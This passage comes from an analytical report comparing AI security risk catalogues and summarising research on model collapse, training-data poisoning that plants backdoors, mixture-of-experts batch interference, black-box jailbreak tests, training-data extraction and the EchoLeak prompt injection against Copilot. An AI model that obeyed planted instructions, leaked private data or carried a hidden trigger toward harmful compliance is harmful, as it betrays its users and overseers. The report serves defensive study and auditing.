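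Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize is sceptical about treating excessive agency as a risk. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting it could make it less secure. His argument concerns the remedy more than the risk. The insurer could let an assistant look for flaws in its own software without letting it email medical reports to strangers.

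OWASP (2026) names developers, system architects, security teams and security executives as the intended readers of its new edition. Readers easily lose track of the evidence behind a ranking once it becomes a checklist. In *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*, the University of Illinois turned the list's entries into questions for its software teams and told them that the top ten risks come from combined data on actual vulnerabilities. No edition of the language model list before 2026 was based on such data.

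Security companies have a commercial interest in the subject. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) welcomed F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo as sponsors, and Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam. Nothing in the announcement suggests sponsors influenced the ranking. But the people who know the most about attacks often sell protection against them, and a vote among practitioners cannot entirely correct for that commercial interest.

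### The attack catalogues of NIST and MITRE

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* gives researchers, companies and regulators common names for attacks on machine learning systems. NIST counted more than 5,000 papers on the subject in two years, compared with fewer than 3,500 from 2011 to 2020, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024).

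NIST's taxonomy separates systems that make predictions, such as a fraud detector, from those that generate content. It then sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to make a system unavailable, corrupt its results or extract private information. For generative systems it adds another goal, making a model do things its developer meant to prevent, which the January 2024 edition called "abuse" and the 2025 edition calls "misuse". The 2025 edition places data and model poisoning among supply-chain attacks on generative AI. It also separates attacks that users type directly into a prompt from indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in other material, such as the insurer's repair bills.

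Most of the evidence behind these categories is experimental. A paper can show that an attack works against a particular model under stated conditions, but usually not how often criminals use the attack or whether it works against a closed model the researchers did not test. The taxonomy also covers defences, and its co-author Apostol Vassilev told Dark Reading that practically all of them are "limited and incomplete".

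McGraw has a more basic objection to cataloguing attacks. He told Farrow that NIST believes it can try the known attacks on a new system and declare the system secure if they fail. Passing such a test would prove little, since the next attacker may try something new. But Vassilev seems to agree. In *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026), he says that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt and that companies must keep looking for new attacks. A common vocabulary is useful even if nobody treats it as a complete test.

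MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of conventional cyber attacks. Both break attacks down into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) counted 16 tactics and 84 techniques in the November 2025 version of ATLAS.

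A security team can use ATLAS to record an attack step by step. If a claimant's hidden text takes control of the insurer's assistant, the team would record LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051). If the assistant then reveals another customer's medical report, the next step is LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057). *From Models to Services* (2026) gives these codes, which let two companies compare attacks without first agreeing on a description.

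The entries in ATLAS have a firmer factual basis than a vote because they record documented attacks, either in the wild or demonstrated by security researchers. However, new risks reach the catalogue late. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for focusing on recorded attacks rather than likely future ones, and found gaps in its coverage of agents and of attacks that combine text with images or sound. ATLAS also does not rank risks by which a company should deal with first. *CORTEX* (2025) cites Hamon and colleagues, who consider ATLAS strong as a classification but note that it has no scoring system.

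### Three risks in four catalogues

Prompt injection, data poisoning and unknown training data show how differently the catalogues treat the same subject.

| | BIML, 2024 | OWASP, 2026 | NIST taxonomy, 2025 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | In the top ten, as prompt manipulation | Ranked first | Indirect prompt injection, separate from direct prompting attacks | LLM Prompt Injection, separate from LLM Jailbreak |
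| Data poisoning | In the top ten, as poison in the data | Ranked fifth, with model poisoning | A supply-chain attack on generative AI | Poison Training Data |
| Unknown training data | Among the black-box concerns | No entry; supply chain is the closest | No entry | No entry |
| Main evidence | Expert analysis and published research | Practitioners' vote, checked against incidents | Research papers | Documented attacks and demonstrations |

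All four include prompt injection, but they define it differently. McGraw's example of prompt manipulation was a user who talks a chatbot out of a refusal. ATLAS lists that as a separate technique, called a jailbreak. The insurer needs to know the difference because a jailbreak by a claimant might produce an embarrassing reply, whereas an instruction hidden in a repair bill could work against a claims handler who has done nothing wrong.

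"Poisoning" is an even looser term. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that an attacker might poison pre-training text, fine-tuning examples, a document store, a tool's description, an agent's memory or even the tests that developers use to evaluate a model. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* is a single entry that covers manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval data. BIML's version is broader still, because it includes bad data from sites such as 4chan even if nobody planted it there to affect a model.

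Only BIML treats unknown training data as a risk in its own right. The NIST taxonomy and ATLAS cover attacks, and a vendor's secrecy about its sources isn't an attack. OWASP's supply-chain entry covers compromised training data, but not data that the customer can't find out about. A company that relied on these three catalogues could therefore complete its checklist without asking what the model was trained on. A different NIST publication, the AI Risk Management Framework, comes closer to BIML, warning that the developer of an AI system may not be open about how it measured risk.

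Anyone can confirm that a vendor has not published its training data, but it is much harder to establish whether this has harmed anyone. By contrast, experiments and documented attacks leave no doubt that prompt injection works, but the vendor's defences change and outsiders have little idea how often it succeeds.

A small number of poisonings in OWASP's incident data is weak evidence that poisoned training data is rare in closed models. To record a case, someone would have to notice the model's strange behaviour, trace it to particular training documents and report it. Outsiders can notice the behaviour but can rarely trace it, because only the vendor has the documents. If a poisoned model gave an insurer's customer bad advice, the incident would probably be recorded as misinformation.

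### Too many lists, or different tools?

In April 2026, representatives of NIST, OWASP, BIML and several other bodies met near Washington to discuss securing AI systems. Goldman, who attended, said the field had overlapping frameworks, competing recommendations and "little agreement on where to start". Rob van der Veer, who founded another OWASP project on AI security, argued that aligning the guidance would give practitioners a clearer path.

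A small company may have to read several long documents to find out that they describe the same attack under different names. A code can also change meaning between editions of the same catalogue. OWASP's LLM04 meant data and model poisoning in 2025 and means supply chain in 2026, so a contract that requires protection against "LLM04" is ambiguous unless it also gives the year.

Attempts to fill the gaps often produce more lists. *MCP-38* (2026) found that existing frameworks only partly covered the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, and proposed a new taxonomy for it. The *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* combines security with privacy, fairness and reliability, which may save auditors time. It also presents its taxonomy to them as a "definitive" checklist for completeness, but nobody can show that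 a list of possible threats is complete. Companies that already use OWASP or ATLAS now have one more document to compare.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* describes a less disordered field, in which the security literature has converged on a small set of authoritative catalogues. Both descriptions can be right, since specialists may agree on which lists matter while newcomers struggle to choose among them.

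There is also a good case for keeping several lists, because one that served every reader would be long, and most readers would need only a small part of it. *MCP-38* compares frameworks by the level at which they work. OWASP's language model list covers components, a separate OWASP list published in December 2025 covers agents, and NIST's risk management framework covers how an organisation is run. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls the language model list clear and practical, but notes that it was not meant to classify attackers' tactics in detail. The insurer's programmers could use that list to check their design, its testers could plan attacks with ATLAS, and its purchasing department could turn BIML's 23 black-box risks into questions for the vendor.

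Cross-references make this division of labour easier, because someone who finds a problem under one name can look it up under another. Invicti reports that the 2026 OWASP document has an appendix linking its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, and giving the version of each. OWASP also published a separate "crosswalk" for companies that already follow other security standards.

However, such links can make the evidence look stronger than it is. The compilers read the same research, attend the same meetings and consult one another's lists, so four entries on data poisoning are not four independent findings. Agreement on a risk also does not mean that anyone has dealt with it. *From Models to Services* notes that OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, all list the abuse of a model service's resources, yet none of the defences it reviewed addresses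 the problem. Researchers have to try a listed attack on a model whose internals they can access to find out whether it works and how much an attacker needs to control.

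## Experiments on models that researchers can open

Researchers can train their own model, introduce a listed risk on purpose and measure the effect. They have done this for two of the risks in BIML's top ten, recursive pollution and poisoned training data. They have also demonstrated a weakness in the architecture of some models that lets one user's request change another user's answer. Training is expensive, so most of the models in these experiments are far smaller than the ones companies sell.

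### Models trained on other models' output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced recursive pollution, which they called model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

Rare cases vanish because a model generates a finite amount of text, which may omit them by chance. Suppose one medical report in 10,000 describes an unusual drug reaction, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 10,000 new reports. On average one of them will describe the reaction, but the chance that none does is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those reports could not learn that the reaction exists, and neither could later models each trained only on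 the previous one's output. If two reports mention it, the second model will learn double the true frequency, but the reaction can still disappear in any later round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in this idealised setting the process must end with every sample the same.

Real models add errors of their own, because a network may be too limited to represent the data or training may bias it towards some patterns. To measure the combined effect, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They used it to generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next generation on that, and continued to a ninth generation. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, was 34 after training on the real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points after training on generated text. Given the start of a passage about medieval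 church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that in most such experiments researchers discarded the old data after each round, whereas new text on the internet is added to what is already there. They trained series of language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models ranged in size from 9 million to about 125 million parameters (roughly, weights). After each round, the latest model generated a new collection, and the researchers either replaced the old stories with the new ones or kept both. The table gives the results for the smallest model. A lower loss means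 better predictions.

| Training data in each new round | Loss in round 1 | Loss in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier stories plus the new ones | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| Only new stories, always the same amount | 1.82 | 2.39 |
| Only new stories, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 |

When new synthetic text replaced the old text each round and the dataset stayed the same size, the loss reached 2.91 by round ten. It reached 9.85 when the researchers used a setting that makes the model choose more likely words, which removes unusual text faster. Using more purely synthetic text slowed the decline but didn't stop it, so the benefit of accumulation came from keeping the old stories and not just from having more text.

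Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a series of linear models, each of which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model has an expected error of

*c* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* the number of input variables and *T* the number of data points added in each round. If new data replaces old, every round adds its noise in full, and the error after *n* rounds is *c* × *n*. If data accumulates, round *i* contributes only 1/*i* of the training set, and its noise has 1/*i*² of the effect on the squared error. The total is then

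*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *c* × π²/6. After ten rounds the error is 10*c* with replacement and about 1.55*c* with accumulation. It stays below 1.65*c* however many rounds follow.

Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends partly on the definition. *Position* (2025), by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, examines 28 papers on model collapse and finds eight definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as an error that keeps growing. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It defines collapse as a lasting loss of accuracy compared with training on real data alone, so an error that settles at 1.65*c* would count. Mathematical results also differ on how far the protection extends. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can protect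 sufficiently well-behaved models, while others collapse severely even if developers keep the old data.

A bigger weakness is that the reply mostly measures average error, which can stay steady while rare cases disappear. McGraw was worried about the fine points that medical experts argue about, and children's stories contain few of those. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written the stories. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces, and there the average error did rise slowly with accumulation. The faces still differed in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. This fits BIML's worry better than the language results do.

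### What developers train on

Schaeffer and colleagues consider complete replacement unrealistic because nobody deletes existing web data after training a model. They expect developers to lose some rare cases, but say it is unclear how many or how quickly. They don't expect a catastrophic loss of quality. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the 2024 reply, so their support for accumulation isn't an independent judgement. However, later evidence about the web supports them on this point.

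In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from web archives covering 2019 to 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

A developer's exposure to machine text also depends on which pages it collects. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6% for the most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% for the least linked, which include many small businesses and personal pages. A developer that prefers well-known sites will collect less machine text but may miss unusual material that appears only on obscure ones.

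Developers also add synthetic text deliberately. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare ways of doing this. On large datasets, models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Training only on rewritten pages did not produce this speedup, and training only on newly generated textbooks gave notably worse results. Kang and colleagues saw patterns typical of model collapse in the textbook mixtures but not with rewritten pages. They tested a single round, so their results don't show what happens when each generation of models rewrites the output of the last.

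*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on data that was up to 50% synthetic. Modest shares of synthetic data worked, and larger models tolerated more, though the safe share also depended on the task.

Even a fully synthetic dataset can work if it stays close to human sources. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a training set that software generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it scored 11 to 17 points higher than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational documents. It lagged behind other small models on tests of broad web knowledge, probably because the source articles covered too little. The share of synthetic text alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. It matters more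 whether each generation still learns from the original material and which parts of it the developer left out.

Developers don't always know which text is machine-generated. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) studies mixed data of unknown origin and proposes using a detector to protect the next model from collapse. A vendor collecting web text might use such a detector, favor older pages, or do neither, and customers normally have no way to find out.

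### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Until recently, studies of poisoned pre-training data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. This suggested that larger models would be safer, because they are trained on more data and an attacker would have to plant more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

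Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean data. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the models produced harmless gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

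The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity had then risen by more than 200 by the end of training. An average poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), so 250 of them contained 420,000.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
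| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share was about 1 token in 29,000 for the smallest model and 1 in 619,000 for the largest. An earlier experiment had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 web pages, so these results make the attack look much more practical.

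Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The pattern held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public service. This shows that poisoned data from a customer can create a backdoor in a closed model, but it gives no information about the data OpenAI used to build the model.

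Several steps separate the pre-training experiments from a successful attack on a commercial product. The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, while a real attacker would need the vendor to collect them and not filter them out. A filter for unreadable text might catch documents full of random tokens, though poison written as ordinary prose would be harder to spot. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. A complicated behaviour, such as an agent stealing files only in certain circumstances, might also take more than 250 documents to implant.

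Their largest model was also small by current standards. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant across a twentyfold increase in model size, so it is unwise to assume that a leading model is safe because its training set is enormous. But this result doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough for a leading model.

### Users whose requests share a batch

Some risks come from the structure of the network and the way a company runs it. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain several sub-networks called experts, and a router saves computing power by sending each token to only a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B, an open-weight model, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. Companies also save money by processing requests from several users together in a batch.

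To keep the hardware evenly busy, a developer may limit how many tokens each expert can accept from a batch. Once an expert is full, the software sends further tokens to a different expert or lets them skip that step. One user's tokens can therefore fill places that another user's tokens would have taken, which may change the other user's answer. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) points out that an attacker could cause this deliberately.

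They demonstrated the principle on Mixtral with a request to add one and one. After they filled the rest of the batch with hostile requests, the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The attack needs several conditions:

- The experts must have limited capacity. Mixtral has no such limit by default, so the researchers had to add one. The attack failed when each expert could accept half or more of the tokens in the batch.
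- The router must assign places in a way that depends on the other requests. In this experiment it worked through the batch in order, and the attack failed when the victim's request came first.
- The attacker's requests must reach the same batch as the victim's. The researchers controlled seven of the eight requests and put the victim's last.

A company could prevent the attack by removing the capacity limit, though this would waste some computing power. Hayes and colleagues also stopped the attack by enlarging the limit, shuffling the order of requests or adding some randomness to the choice of experts. They call the experiment a toy setting and say it is unclear whether such attacks threaten deployed models.

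Even so, it is a clear example of a design flaw. The router and the batching software can each work as intended, and an analyst can see the problem only by considering them together. The insurer's diagram of its claims assistant would need an arrow from other customers' requests to the insurer's own answers. Few customers would think to draw that arrow, and only the vendor knows whether the connection exists.

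### From an open model to a closed one

Each of these experiments shows that a risk is possible. Checking whether the insurer's closed model has that risk requires facts that the vendor rarely publishes. For recursive pollution, these include how much machine-written text the vendor used, whether it kept older human text and how it treated rare material. For poisoning, they include how the vendor filtered its sources and how later training affected any backdoor. For interference between users, they include whether the model has experts, what limits apply to them and how the service groups requests.

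Testing the finished service can't easily replace this information. If the assistant doesn't know about a rare illness, the cause could be recursive pollution, or the illness may never have been in the training data. A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to type it by chance, and there are mathematical limits on proving that no hidden behaviour exists. If an answer changes from one request to the next, other users may not be the cause, because most services choose words partly at random.

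Assuming that whatever happened in an open model also happens in a closed one is a mistake known as the surrogate fallacy, and it is common in published research. It can lead researchers to overstate a danger, for example if they apply findings from the altered version of Mixtral to every mixture-of-experts service. They can also miss a danger, because an attack that fails on an open model may succeed on a closed model with weaker filters.

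Experiments on open models are more useful for testing general arguments. For example, the experiments of Souly and colleagues give the insurer good reason to reject any vendor's argument that a few hundred bad documents would be too few to matter among billions. The insurer can instead ask what the vendor's filters remove, whether anyone has tested them with planted documents, and whether an outside reviewer may see the results.

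## Tests of closed models through their public interfaces

The insurer can test the model through its existing account without waiting for the vendor's answers. It can send a few hundred repair bills with instructions planted in them and count how often the assistant follows those instructions. Researchers have used such black-box access to find weaknesses in commercial chatbots and to identify some of the text in their secret training data.

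### Testing the product itself

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor of an AI system should have at least black-box access. They compare it with three other types of access: to the training data, to the training procedure, and to the model's "skeleton" (its design without the weights).

Each of these can expose a problem. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave an emotional reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify or drop that weighting.

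But none of the three determines how the finished model behaves. Models trained on the same data, or with the same procedure, may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, which specialists call model multiplicity. An auditor avoids this problem by testing the trained model, because that is the product customers will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. A black-box test can show that a model failed, though it may not explain why.

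Black-box tests also have practical advantages. The vendor reveals no trade secrets, the auditor can try situations that have not yet occurred, and the same test still works after the vendor changes the model's design. Software may be easier to audit than people. Recruiters who know they are being audited can pretend to be fairer than they normally are, whereas a hiring program can process the same test applications repeatedly.

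Cen and Alur go further and say the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. For a hosted language model, this is true only if the auditor's requests reach the same model, filters and hidden instructions as everyone else's. The results also cover only the inputs the auditor tried.

### From behaviour to causes

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses black-box tests to make claims about architecture. It describes 41 risk patterns and groups them by mechanism. The groups include disguised instructions, instructions delivered through an image or a recording, and material planted early in a conversation to take effect later.

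Schwarz, an independent researcher, tested three commercial models (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) through their APIs and ran Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini locally. The tests ran from 20 August to 10 September 2025. Each trial began with a new session and normally used the provider's default settings. Single-message tests generally had 100 trials per model, and longer conversations had 50.

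Each trial was scored on whether the model recovered a disguised meaning, whether it then produced something a person could act on, such as code or a detailed plan, and whether it refused. Schwarz fixed these criteria before collecting the data, and two reviewers labelled at least a fifth of the trials in each experiment.

Every rate comes with a 95% Wilson interval, a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For *k* events in *n* trials, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

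[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

In one experiment, the models had to decode text and do nothing else. Schwarz presented the same text in two ways. The table shows how often each model did more than decode it.

| Model | First presentation | 95% interval | Second presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 35 of 100 | 26.4–44.7% | 0 of 100 |
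| GPT-4o | 24 of 100 | 16.7–33.2% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 of 100 | 4.1–15.0% | 0 of 100 |

The text was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the presentation affected the outcome. The intervals clearly separate DeepSeek from Gemini, but not from GPT-4o. The second presentation may not be perfectly safe despite the zeros, because the Wilson interval for 0 out of 100 extends to 3.7%.

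Schwarz attributes such results to a gap between processing stages. A filter checks the text when it arrives, the system decodes it later, and nothing checks the decoded version before the model acts on it. Schwarz calls this an "architectural failure mode" and traces many of the study's patterns to trust passed from one stage to the next without a check.

The outputs fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Training may have taught the model to act when given certain kinds of task. The vendor's hidden instructions may affect one case more than the other, or an output filter may catch only one kind of answer. A tester would see the same replies in each case, though an engineer with access to the service could tell these causes apart. Similar behavior in models from several companies is some evidence that the architecture is the cause, but the companies also use similar data and training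 methods, which could explain it instead.

Schwarz acknowledges that he could not see the models' internal routing or safety logic, and asks readers to treat the stronger statements as hypotheses. The study also defines its failure modes by observable behaviour, so "architectural" can be read as a label for a recurring pattern rather than a finding about how the vendors built their systems.

Limits in the evidence give further reason for caution about the title's claim. Nine of the 41 patterns have no measurements, including "Unverified Trust Propagation", the weakness that the title describes, in which one component trusts another's output without checking it. Other patterns rest on simulations. To study instructions hidden in images, Schwarz typed in the text that image-reading software would probably have produced. A real product might label that text as coming from an image or send it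 through another filter, so the simulation does not test the trust boundary in question.

Readers can't check the scoring in detail either. Schwarz published cleaned-up prompts and the scoring rules, but offers the full transcripts only to affected vendors and peer reviewers. This is a reasonable precaution, since the transcripts could help attackers, but it means other researchers have to repeat the tests to confirm the results.

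Schwarz recommends treating any decoded or converted text as untrusted until it has been checked again. The insurer can add that check to its own software without knowing whether the weakness lies in the model, the filters or the connection between them.

### Recognising training data in the output

A black-box test can reveal some of a model's training data, because language models memorise some of the passages they learn from and may reproduce them word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used this to identify part of the training data behind ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

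The researchers' main difficulty was recognising memorised text without a copy of OpenAI's training data. They combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte corpus and searched it for passages from the chatbot's output. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. To choose this threshold, they looked at news articles written after the largest training collections were created. Apart from quotations, these articles shared no more than 25 consecutive tokens with older text, so the researchers doubled that number. They also excluded repetitive text such as lists of numbers.

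At first ChatGPT looked unusually private. In 50 million tokens of output, only 0.02% belonged to a matching passage, compared with 0.031% for a small open-weight model, OPT-1.3B. Then the researchers found a type of input that caused ChatGPT to stop responding in its usual conversational style and produce training data 150 times as often. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Some contained real people's contact details.

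These matches are very unlikely to be coincidences, because they included random strings such as an exact Bitcoin address. The total is an underestimate. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, although their corpus contained only 70. If a chatbot can search the web, testers would also have to make sure that it had not looked the passage up.

A failed search is much less informative than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, although it had already produced all of them in response to other inputs. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model with less conversational training, completed 75%. The researchers concluded that the chatbot's privacy would be difficult to test without more access to both the chatbot and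 its underlying model.

Later systems have also reproduced long passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered almost word for word using the settings that worked best.

| System | Share of the book recovered | Had to get around safeguards? |
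|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. They used different settings for each of the four systems and don't claim to rank them by risk. They could also recognize recovered text more easily than Nasr and colleagues could, because they could compare the output with the book.

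The insurer could use the same approach to look for one of its own documents in a vendor's model, but not to list everything the vendor had collected or to find a poisoned document whose wording it did not know.

Researchers can easily read too much into a negative result. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models had been trained on PrimeVul, a public collection of real software vulnerabilities. They gave three closed and four open-weight models the beginnings of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 pieces of code. No model completed any of them, and the researchers called this strong evidence that the models had not been trained on PrimeVul.

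A rough calculation suggests more caution. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier findings that many models can complete about 1% of their training passages when given the preceding text. If a model trained on all 200 items had an independent 1% chance of completing each one, it would still fail on every one with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The probability would be higher for a chatbot that rarely completes even memorised passages. As further evidence, Evertz and colleagues found no pages from the relevant projects in the web archives that OpenAI listed as sources for GPT-3, but those archives don't show what later models or other companies used.

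### A flaw that the vendor confirmed

Flaws in applications are easier to confirm. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security warned Microsoft about a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. In an attack that Aim Security named EchoLeak, an outsider could plant instructions that made Copilot disclose private information without the victim clicking on anything.

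According to The Decoder, Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. Aim Security held back the details until Microsoft had dealt with those, and published them about five months after its first warning. The flaw is listed in the international register of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

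A tester can establish this without inspecting the model's weights or training data, by putting a harmless secret in a test account, attempting the attack and seeing whether the secret gets out. The vendor can repeat the test, and both sides can run it again after a repair. Aim Security and Microsoft also did not have to agree on how far the model itself was to blame.

Poisoned training data is harder to confirm, because an outsider can rarely trace strange answers to particular documents. Even if the vendor accepted the report, it might have to retrain the model to remove the problem. Nasr and colleagues faced a milder version of this difficulty. OpenAI worked with them to mitigate the attack on ChatGPT, but blocking one way of extracting memorised text does not remove the text from the weights.

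Outsiders still depended on Microsoft for some of the facts about EchoLeak. The company said the attack had not affected any customers, but only someone with access to its logs could check this. Customers can't look up whether they have the repaired version, as they could with a program on their own computers. The record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, has a dash in place of the affected version number.

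### Which model did they test?

To repeat a test, researchers need to know exactly which model the first team used, but published studies often omit this. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Each paper had two independent reviewers, drawn from a team of 15, who looked for nine common methodological mistakes. Every paper contained at least one. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems that the reviewers found.

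| Problem | Papers affected, at least in part or probably | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the model | 62 | 0 |
| Test material that may have been in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions about models that nobody tested | 34 | 5 |
| Inputs too long for the model to process | 24 | 10 |
| Results that may depend on the wording of the prompt | 23 | 5 |

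The most common problem was an unclear model version, which fully affected 53 papers (73.6%) and partly affected another nine. Evertz and colleagues examined how much this matters by running the same security test on several snapshots of OpenAI's models. They gave each snapshot a secret with instructions not to reveal it, then made about 1,000 attempts to extract the secret using 16 types of attack.

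| Name | Success rate of the attacks, from the oldest snapshot to the newest |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

A paper that tested "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore have reported either 4.63% or 16.11%, depending on the snapshot, and readers would not have known why another team's figure differed so much. Attacks succeeded over three times as often on the newer snapshot, so customers can't assume that an update improves security. With 1,000 independent attempts each, the Wilson intervals would be about 3.5–6.1% and 14.0–18.5%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The differences between the GPT-4o snapshots are less certain because they compare about ten successful attacks with only one or two.

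Versions of a model can also differ in how they classify text. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study of hate speech whose authors had named their model only as GPT-4. The system found 82% of the hateful posts with the June 2023 snapshot and 41% with a preview version from January 2024. The newer version applied a narrower definition of hate, so it missed more hateful posts but wrongly flagged fewer posts as hateful.

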